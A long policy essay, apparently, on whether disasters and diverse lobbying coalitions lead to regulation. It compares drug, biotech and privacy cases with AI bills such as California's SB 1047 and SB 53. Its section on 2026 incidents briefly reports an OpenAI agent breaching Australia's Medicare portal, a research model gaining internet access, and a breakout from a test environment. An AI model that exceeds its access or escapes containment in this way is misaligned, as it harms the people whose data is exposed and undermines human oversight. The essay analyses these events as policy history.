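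*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), by garrison, also calls for much more public attention, even if it comes from partisans. The post notes that President Trump retreated on tariffs and on the occupation of Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. In both cases, though, critics were trying to stop something, and Leicht agrees that attention works well for that. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, reports experiments in which politicising AI reduced people's willingness to mobilise, which is another reason for caution.

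It may be too late to settle terms before AI becomes a prominent issue. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett 2026) reports that voters at a September meeting with a congresswoman in New Jersey asked about self-improving machines taking over the world. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and many of those voters may have been thinking about a data centre being built near their home. Even if AI as a whole is no longer obscure, the details of model testing could still be obscure enough to negotiate in private.

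## Do disasters bring regulation?

A disaster could draw public attention to even the details of model testing, which would end any private negotiation over them. It might also get a strong law passed. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) points out that scholars commonly say new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. Their examples range from the gas leak at Bhopal in India to Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat industry. Some of these events led to strict laws within months, while others led to a law only after a decade or not at all.

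To compare the cases, it helps to ask whether a bill was ready, whether an alliance had organised behind it, whether people could tell what had caused the harm, whether the industry was divided, and how long the law took.

### Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

In the early 1930s, a 1906 law governed American medicines. It banned adulterated and mislabelled products but did not require anyone to test a drug for safety. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement in June 1933, and it took five years to pass. Cavers, who helped write the first draft, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

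FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981) describes industry opposition to that draft as "total and overwhelming". Food and drug businesses operated in every congressional district, so every member of the House had constituents who disliked the bill. Companies were somewhat divided, but most of those that stood to gain from higher standards feared the new burdens more.

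The bill's supporters were a handful of members of Congress, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and national women's organisations. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that it had little or no power to stop. A visiting journalist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". The most militant consumer group attacked the bill as too weak and demanded Copeland's removal as committee chairman.

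Cavers thought that some law was nearly always likely to pass, and that the fight was over which provisions would survive. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict the government's power to seize mislabelled medicines. In 1936 the bill died because the House refused, by 190 votes to 70, to give the FDA even partial control of advertising. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, which then stalled in the House.

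That September a Tennessee company began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug effective against streptococcal infections. Its chemist had used a poisonous solvent, and the company had tested the product only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the death toll at 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

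The American Medical Association's laboratory soon identified the solvent as the cause. The law was clearly inadequate. As Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

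Copeland responded with a short bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them not unsafe. The Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate, and a House committee added a fuller version to the main bill. President Roosevelt signed that bill on June 25, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

None of the earlier versions of the bill had contained this duty. Cavers believed that a more ambitious bill with a licensing system would have had no political chance, and that the poisonings could have happened even if Congress had passed the 1933 draft. So the disaster both sped up a stalled bill and strengthened it, moving it from punishing bad products after sale to checking new drugs before sale.

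The disaster overcame opposition to the one duty that would have prevented it, but it gave reformers much less help in the other disputes, which the old balance of power decided. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which the reformers considered too lenient. Apple growers, who feared limits on pesticide residues, won a new way to challenge the government's rules in court, although negotiators softened it at the end.

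Sources disagree about how much the public mattered. In *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, Junod (2018) doubts that the law could have passed without public support. Cavers complained that most people hardly knew the bill existed. The *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Both may be right, since women's organisations could press Congress on a bill that most voters had never heard of. The last steps were still slow. Junod tells a story, which may not be true, that one of the final holdouts in the Senate panicked at a rumour that Shirley Temple would play a poisoned child in a film.

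### Thalidomide in Washington and London

The next big American drug law grew out of an inquiry into prices. From 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on drug company profits, which showed, for example, that patients paid 14 cents for a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to make. The bill that followed 17 months of testimony would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years for a fixed fee of 8 percent, and to prove that their drugs worked (Wilkening 2019, *The price of pills*).

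Drug makers presented the bill as an attack on free enterprise, which was a powerful argument during the Cold War. The American Medical Association, which depended on drug advertisements in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, the Kennedy administration withdrew its support, and the bill stalled.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, used the 1938 law to hold up the manufacturer's application and ask for better evidence of safety. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his bill. Americans then learned that the company had already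 given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for "trials", and 17 women who took them later reported babies with deformities.

Both houses passed Kefauver's bill unanimously on October 2, less than three months later. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days, and the Senate's 2026 draft on AI models seems to leave a similar default in place. The 1962 law required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold (FDA, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*), which put medicines fully on the fifth rung.

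Congress removed the limits on patents and prices. KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu* notes that senators were still holding hearings on drug prices 60 years later. But Congress did pass the requirement to prove that a drug works, even though thalidomide worked as a sedative and the problem was that it was dangerous. A campaigner with a finished bill can therefore use a disaster to pass somewhat more than the disaster justifies, as long as the extra requirement seems related.

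British women had taken thalidomide on the open market, so Britain had at least as much reason to act as the United States. Its first response, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, was a committee on drug safety and a "yellow card" system for reporting side effects. Parliament did not pass a Medicines Act until 1968, and the act took effect only in 1971. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* reports that even then the act let doctors go on using thousands of older drugs without review. British officials had already been discussing reform in private when the scandal broke, but nobody had a bill before Parliament, whereas Kefauver already had one before Congress.

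The two countries together are better evidence than either alone, because the shock was the same and the country that suffered less acted much faster. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States also had an established drug agency that could help draft the new provisions, and Kelsey, who worked there, became a heroine.

Both American laws have lasted, though critics think they did a lot of harm. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 in the decade after it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the two laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames them for locking drug development into unreliable animal tests. Some of the drugs that the old rules would have let through were presumably useless, so the fall in approvals doesn't show how much patients lost.

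### Recombinant DNA, an alarm without a disaster

Experts in genetic engineering raised the alarm before anything had gone wrong, and no disaster followed. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might cause a new epidemic. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume.

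The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned their principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines called for stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, from ordinary laboratory benches up to airlocks and protective suits. They were not law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding. Sources differ on whether private companies followed them voluntarily. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most companies chose to comply, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies used their existing powers to compel them.

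Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none became law, though Congress had seemed certain to go further. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described "impending federal legislation" that would cover industry too.

The bills failed largely because members of Congress disagreed about administration, above all about whether federal law should preempt local rules. Safety standards mattered little, since nearly everyone expected any law to adopt the NIH guidelines. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already set its own rules for Harvard and MIT, and scientists feared that other towns would go further. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that the House bill would have overridden such rules, while Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have let local governments set stricter rules than the federal ones. Preemption also divides supporters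 of federal AI safety law today.

Some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm also became convinced that the work was safe, and they lobbied hard against Kennedy's bill. Walter Sullivan, a journalist who followed the debate, found it ironic that they changed their minds just as a law was close to passing. In 1979 the NIH relaxed its guidelines for the most common experiments, which had produced no harmful effects.

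The recombinant DNA guidelines are probably the best historical case for the fourth view. Experts wrote workable rules early and could revise them as they learned more. But in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, recalls five years of "recriminations and anxiety" after the meeting. The guidelines also depended on a government agency that funded most of the research and could stop funding it. Frontier AI developers fund their own research, so the US government has no comparable hold over them. And because no epidemic came, the case can't show whether guidelines would have been enough if the danger had been real.

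### Mad cows and modified crops

The mad cow disease crisis contributed a good deal to European opposition to genetically modified crops, though it had nothing to do with them. Cattle had caught the disease from feed containing meat and bone meal. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that the disease was probably linked to a fatal brain disease in humans. Ships carrying genetically modified American soya reached European ports that autumn.

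Opposition to genetically modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to remove modified food, several governments banned particular crops, and by 1999 the EU had stopped approving new ones. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates the relevance of mad cow disease to modified crops as low, but the most likely link is lost trust in officials. People who had just heard that officials were wrong about beef had little reason to believe them about soya. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in Scotland, announced in 1997, may also have added to the unease, although it harmed no one.

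European opponents of genetically modified food could get it blocked under existing law. A 1990 directive required approval before anyone released a modified organism, so governments only had to withhold approval. The veto points that usually block regulation helped it here, because nothing could be sold without approval. In the United States, the FDA had decided in 1992 to treat most modified foods like ordinary ones, and opponents would have needed Congress to reverse that. When modified maize approved only for animals was found in taco shells in 2000, companies recalled the food, but Congress passed no approval law.

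The EU began approving imports of genetically modified crops again in 2004, under stricter rules on labelling and tracing, so AI Impacts overstates the case when it writes that the European moratorium persists. European farmers do still grow very few of these crops.

Policies adopted after a shock are sometimes only loosely connected to it. After the attacks of September 2001, officials and writers who had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein since the 1990s gained influence, although Iraq had played no part in the attacks. Similarly, an AI disaster won't necessarily help the policy that best fits it. It will help whichever group seems to have been right in general, which may be the group that wants a military race.

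### Snowden and Cambridge Analytica

Data protection offers another comparison between Europe and the United States. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. Companies and some governments lobbied to weaken it, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that American intelligence collected data from large internet companies.

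Support for stricter data protection grew in the European Parliament after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. An early draft of the GDPR had restricted companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign authorities, but the Commission removed that clause under American pressure before publishing the proposal. After the disclosures, a parliamentary committee put a version of it back, and in March 2014 the full Parliament backed the regulation by 621 votes to 10. National governments moved more slowly, so the GDPR became law only in April 2016. It took effect two years later, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

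The GDPR was also poorly matched to the problem Snowden had exposed, which was spying by a state. It mainly governs companies and public bodies and excludes national security. It benefited from the revelations because it had already been proposed when people wanted something done about privacy.

The American scandal came in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. This time the culprits were companies, the victims were mostly American voters, and the connection to privacy law was obvious. Facebook's chief executive testified before Congress for two days, and the Federal Trade Commission later fined the company $5 billion. But Congress had no general privacy bill that both parties supported until 2022. A House committee approved that bill by 53 votes to 2, but it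 never reached the floor, and a successor failed in 2024. Legislators disagreed over whether both bills should override stronger state laws and whether they should let individuals sue.

California acted within about three months of the scandal. A property developer had already been collecting signatures to put a privacy law on the November ballot, and legislators passed their own version in June 2018 in exchange for the initiative's withdrawal. Washington faced the same scandal, but only California had a drafted law and a deadline.

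### ChatGPT as a shock

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 hurt nobody directly, so it is a doubtful example of a focusing event. But the chatbot reached about 100 million users in two months, and politicians who had ignored AI began to talk about its dangers. Their response depended heavily on what they had already prepared.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly with particular uses of AI in mind, such as hiring and policing. The proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose models, but negotiators added duties for them before the act became law in the spring of 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Similarly, in 1938 Congress added the approval of new drugs to a bill that others had written for a different purpose. The AI Act reaches the top rung, but its survival is less certain than that of the drug laws.

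Britain had no such bill. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. The government held an international summit in November 2023 and founded an institute to test models. Developers gave the institute access voluntarily, so the result was on the first rung.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government, a duty close to the third rung. A president can issue an order quickly because it needs no votes in Congress, but a new president can cancel it just as quickly, and this one lasted 15 months.

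States were slower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures in 2024. California's governor vetoed the most prominent safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. California later enacted a weaker law, on the second and third rungs, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

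### The incidents of 2026

The shocks of 2026 involved actual misconduct by AI systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning tougher rules but had not yet adopted them.

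The cause of the Medicare breach was unusually clear, since everyone could name the company and the kind of system. But the harm was small, and the government learned of the breach three months after it happened, whereas sulfanilamide was national news within days. A reporting duty like New York's 72-hour rule is meant to shorten such delays, although it works only if the developer itself notices the breach.

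OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited internet access. The top rung would let a government order a model halted, but a pause that a company chooses is on the first rung. Such a pause could help or hurt the case for regulation, because it shows that a halt is practical but also lets the company argue that nobody needs to compel one.

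The White House Accord dates from September 29, during the second pause. On December 3 the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* by Reuters (2026). This matches the fourth rung in content but remains voluntary. It is also hard to say how much the incidents contributed, because the administration had been discussing oversight since the spring.

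The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks has probably done more damage than either the breach or the events behind the pauses, but it is a weaker argument for imposing duties on frontier developers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency added that the methods were not new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Many of the attackers used cheap open models. An opponent of regulation can reasonably reply that victims should improve their defences, and that a law on the largest American developers would miss much of the problem. The British agency and the FBI responded with warnings, which are not binding.

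Congress has not yet passed a law in response to the July breakout from OpenAI's test environment, and it has already taken longer than it did after the thalidomide disaster. It took about eight months after the sulfanilamide poisonings, and the same delay this time would last until about March 2027.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Bill ready? | Alliance organised? | Cause clear? | Industry divided? | Result and time after the shock |
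|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | Yes, without approval of new drugs | Yes, mainly women's groups | Yes | A little | Check before sale, 8 months |
| Thalidomide, US, 1962 | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Little sign of it | Full approval, under 3 months |
| Thalidomide, Britain, 1961 | No | Little sign of it | Yes | Unclear | Approval of new drugs, 7 years to pass and 10 to take effect |
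| Recombinant DNA, US, 1975 | Yes, at least twelve | Yes, on both sides | No harm occurred | Scientists were | Funding conditions in 16 months, no law |
| Mad cow disease and modified crops, EU, 1996 | An approval law already existed | Yes | Yes, but unrelated to crops | Yes, supermarkets left | Halt to approvals, about 3 years |
| Modified maize in food, US, 2000 | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Recall, no approval law |
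| Snowden, EU, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mainly about spying | Unclear | GDPR, nearly 3 years |
| Cambridge Analytica, US, 2018 | Only in California | Split over preemption | Yes | Partly | 3 months in California, no federal law in 2022 or 2024 |
| ChatGPT, EU, 2022 | Yes, without a chapter on general-purpose models | Partly | No direct harm | Partly | AI Act, 18 months |
| AI incidents, US, 2026 | Yes, several | Yes, but split over preemption | For some incidents | Yes | Voluntary accord, no federal law by early December |

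In these cases, the best predictor of a fast law is a bill that was already moving. Legislators who had one usually acted within three years, and sometimes within months. Recombinant DNA is the exception. Congress considered a dozen bills and passed none, so having a bill is not enough if its supporters disagree about preemption and public fear fades. A clear cause seems to matter less than one would expect. Europeans restricted genetically modified crops because of mad cow disease, which the crops had not caused, while the Cambridge Analytica scandal had an obvious cause and led to no US federal law. A deeply divided industry was not necessary for the two American drug laws either.

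These judgements are rough. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, more than the number of cases, so the table can't separate the effect of one condition from another. A bill is also easier to call "ready" once it has passed. The 1937 bill was ready in the sense that it existed, but it lacked the duty people now remember it for.

### Disasters that changed little

A bigger problem, as with the invented accident bills, is that people remember these cases partly because laws followed.

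When Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people in 1937, the head of the FDA reminded the public of other dangerous products, including dinitrophenol, a drug that had killed some patients and blinded others over several years, and a painkiller that damaged the liver. Congress had not acted on those earlier deaths, though they occurred in the same country under the same inadequate law, some of them while Copeland's bill was pending. They were scattered over years, whereas the elixir killed its victims within a couple of months and was the only product to blame. This is the closest the old cases come to a controlled comparison, and it supports Birkland's emphasis on suddenness. It also gives reason to doubt that a steady rise in AI-assisted crime would produce a law.

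AI Impacts lists several more shocks that had little effect on policy, but warns that it did not research every example thoroughly. COVID-19 killed millions, and the possibility that it escaped from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research, but policy did not change significantly. Uncertainty about the cause probably helped opponents of a ban. Extreme weather makes some people more worried about climate change, but its effect on climate policy is unclear.

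A shock that doesn't lead to a law may still make one more likely after a later shock. In 1964 Americans learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings and more research hospitals set up review committees, but Congress passed no national law. In 1972 the press revealed that government doctors in Alabama had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study them. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to similar review boards at every institution with federal research money. On this reading, the 2026 incidents could matter even if they produce no law themselves, because they have already led to bills and a draft shutdown power for California.

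Where a disaster happens can matter less than who is organised to use it. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut all its nuclear reactors and later reopened some. Germany decided to close all of its own, and did. It had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had won a phase-out law in 2002, though a later government postponed the closures. This fits the second view, in which a shock helps a coalition that has spent decades preparing.

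### When shocks lead to treaties

Agreements between countries face a harder test, because no parliament can outvote a government that refuses to sign. A comparison of international responses to nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics suggests that treaties are more likely when five conditions hold:

- An institution already exists that has technical experts and can bring rival governments together.
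- The cause of the harm is beyond reasonable dispute.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
- A workable solution is available.

The April 1986 Chernobyl explosion met all five conditions. Radioactive fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and workers at a Swedish plant detected it before Moscow admitted the accident. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had staff who could draft treaties. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early warning and one on assistance. Three Mile Island, whose effects stayed inside the United States, had produced no treaty. The 1987 ozone agreement also followed long preparation.

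Fukushima had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. COVID-19 was far deadlier than either and spread worldwide, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined it. The World Health Organization existed throughout, but having an institution in place couldn't make up for the dispute over the virus's origin and the rivalry between the United States and China.

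The five conditions overlap, and drawing them from a handful of famous cases raises the same selection problem as before. They are more useful for identifying what is missing. Unlike most cyberattacks, the Medicare breach crossed a border and had a known cause. But no international body for AI combines experts, members and drafting staff as the atomic agency does, and the American and Chinese governments each treat AI as a source of national power.

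## Do diverse alliances win more often than narrow ones?

In a legislature, unlike in treaty talks, a majority can overrule whoever refuses to agree. Supporters of cross-interest alliances think breadth is the best way to build that majority. Political scientists have tested this idea on thousands of bills, regulations and lobbying campaigns. Diverse alliances often do better than narrow ones, though not on every kind of issue, and adding more groups of the same kind seems to help very little.

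### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) followed 98 federal issues for about four years each. To avoid the usual mistake of studying only famous fights, the researchers drew a random sample of organisations that lobby the US government, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. They did this between 1999 and 2002. The issues ranged from trade with China to pay for nursing-home patients' social workers.

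They sorted the people active on each issue into "sides". A side is everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they work together, so it is looser than an alliance.

Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage. Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When it did change, the change was usually significant (27 of 40 cases) rather than modest (13).

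The number of advocates on a side hardly mattered. Its correlation with success after four years was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Size could therefore account for only about 1 percent of the variation in success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Money was no better at predicting success.

Allies in government mattered more. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008) reports that the side with more high-level officials won on 78 percent of the issues where the two sides could be compared, while the side whose groups had more members won on 50 percent. The president's position made the largest difference. A side defending existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29 percent if it was. For sides seeking change, opposition from the administration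 cut the chance of success from 24 to 6 percent.

Baumgartner argues that resources have a weak effect because existing policy already reflects earlier contests. If banks are powerful, they probably got a favourable student loan system years ago. Their power then explains why the current system favours them, but it doesn't predict whether the next change will.

The study offers suggestive evidence at best that mixed coalitions win more often. On 11 issues business faced labour unions, and the unions won 2 (18 percent). On another 16, business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, and these mixed coalitions won 7 (44 percent). If the nine wins were distributed at random among the 27 contests, the unions would get two or fewer about one time in six. The issues also differed between the two groups.

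### Measuring diversity

Later researchers measured diversity directly. A common method is to take each type of group's share of a coalition's members, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from 1. For example, a coalition of ten organisations backing a bill on testing AI models might include four safety groups, three unions, two churches and one company. Its score would be 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70. A coalition of a hundred safety groups would score 0, because they are all of one type.

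The score depends on the categories. If the researcher counts safety groups, unions and churches together as "citizen groups", the same ten organisations score only 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.

In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, the political scientist Geoff Lorenz describes data on the groups that publicly supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Bills with supporters from many industries and causes were substantially more likely to get a committee to work on them, which is the first big hurdle in Congress. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Diversity helped most when the parties split control of the government.

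Lorenz thinks committee chairs treat a varied list of supporters as a sign that a bill can survive later stages. Chairs have little time and don't want to waste it on a bill that will fail on the floor. But his result concerns only the agenda, and an AI bill that clears a committee may still fail later. His data also came from a nonprofit that covered about a fifth of bills and favoured prominent ones.

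The evidence from California's legislature is similar. In *Interest Groups and Climate Policymaking in California, 2001-2020*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found that letters of support from smaller, less politically active groups made a climate bill more likely to pass committee.

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) covers lobbying of federal agencies instead of legislators. When an agency proposes a rule, anyone can send comments, and groups often sign one together. Dwidar collected these joint comments on nearly 350 rules from 2005 to 2015 and used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that reappeared in the final rules. She credited a coalition with more influence when its comment shared more wording with the final rule.

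She distinguished organisational diversity from bipartisanship. An alliance between a company and a civil liberties group is organisationally diverse, while one between a Democratic-leaning group and a Republican-leaning group is bipartisan. Organisational diversity was associated with much more influence, but bipartisanship was not. She suggests in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019) that different kinds of organisation bring different information, and that an agency finds a proposal more credible when they agree on it.

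Dwidar's finding is awkward for alliances that advertise their ideological range, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. But a Senate leader usually needs votes from both parties and civil servants don't, so the finding is probably more relevant to the officials who will one day write testing standards than to the senators who would have to authorise them. Her measure can also mislead, because a coalition that correctly guesses what an agency wants will match the agency's wording without having influenced it.

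In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), Dwidar studied groups that represent women, racial minorities, Native nations and the poor. Their influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged members was linked to the characteristics of the coalitions they worked in, including organisational diversity, and not simply to working in a coalition.

The most important qualification is that the advantage of diversity depends on how much lobbying an issue attracts. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined whether 122 coalitions got the policy they wanted on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that mixed different kinds of interest were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues with a lot of lobbying, but less successful on issues with little.

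Junk's explanation is that mixed coalitions are hard to maintain, because partners have to bargain with each other and may embarrass their own supporters. When many groups are fighting over an issue, politicians worry more about a result without broad support, and the partners have a stronger reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, the partners face the same difficulties, but politicians care less about how broad their support is. Junk measured attention among lobbyists, not voters, but her result still somewhat supports Leicht's preference for narrow groups while an issue is obscure.

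### Popular bills attract allies

None of these studies assigned coalitions to bills at random, and a bill that is likely to pass may attract diverse supporters because people like to be on the winning side.

Suppose a legislature considers 100 easy bills, of which 80 percent pass, and 100 hard ones, of which 10 percent pass. Diverse alliances form behind 70 of the easy bills and 20 of the hard ones, but have no effect on whether they pass. Of the 90 bills with diverse support, 58 pass, or 64 percent. Of the other 110, 32 pass, or 29 percent. Diverse support appears to more than double a bill's chances, but only because the alliances formed mostly behind easy bills.

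Diverse alliances may also look less useful than they are if campaigners recruit unusual partners only when a bill is in danger. Controlling statistically for a bill's topic and sponsor helps, but nobody can measure how appealing the bill was before anyone lobbied for it.

Lorenz's explanation also supports Leicht's point about recruited campaigners. If a committee chair reads diverse support as a sign that a bill is popular, a church campaign funded by a safety group will lose its value once the chair learns about the funding.

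Case studies can sometimes show what the partners did. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) found that groups representing the poor, when lobbying over the American welfare reform of 1996, made up for their lack of resources by working with varied partners and choosing different ones for different issues. Anti-abortion groups, for example, joined liberal groups in opposing the "family cap", a proposal to refuse extra benefits for children born to mothers already on welfare. The anti-abortion groups feared that it would encourage abortions, and the liberal groups thought it cruel. The alliance got Congress to leave the cap out of the national requirements and let states decide, but it could not secure a better law overall. Congress still passed the wider reform, which ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families.

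### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt to put strong duties on frontier developers. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it because they feared catastrophe. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, and Elon Musk, whose AI company the bill would have covered.

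OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, but so did people with less obvious interests. Start-up founders feared costs that only large companies could bear. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other academics thought it would discourage developers from releasing open models, which universities rely on. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress argued against it, partly because they wanted a federal approach.

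SB 1047's diverse supporters lost to opponents who were arguably as varied. Looking only at the supporters would make the bill's defeat seem like a failure of diversity.

Wiener made large concessions in August 2024, dropping a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it, and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had criticised the original bill, then wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, even if nobody used them for anything risky, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

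### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise on safeguards. This put Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, in charge, but the reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill.

In their final report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that the state collect reports of harm after a model's release. They also accepted that a government can reasonably act on harms predicted from modelling and historical comparisons, without waiting for a disaster. This gave Wiener an answer to people who called catastrophic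 risk speculative.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he expanded it based on the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed the bill outright. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
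|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | The same computing threshold, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write it, publish it and follow it |
| General duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage | None |
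| Release | Forbidden if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Cloud computing | Providers must check who is buying enough power to train such a model | Dropped |
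| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, mainly for staff who work on safety |
| Risks from internal use | Covered by the general duty | Regular summaries to the state |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first serious violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047 but is $1 million under SB 53. A developer that can spend that much on training might treat a $1 million fine as an ordinary business expense.

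SB 1047 reached the fourth rung because it required audits, and it came near the fifth because a court could have penalised a developer for releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 reaches only the second and third. The report's influence does not fully explain this retreat, because the report favoured outside evaluation. Wiener's July draft of SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

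Newsom's stated reason for the veto doesn't explain it either. SB 53 kept the computing threshold he had complained about and added a revenue test that excludes even more developers of smaller models. More likely, he would accept a size-based threshold for disclosure, but not for liability and limits on release.

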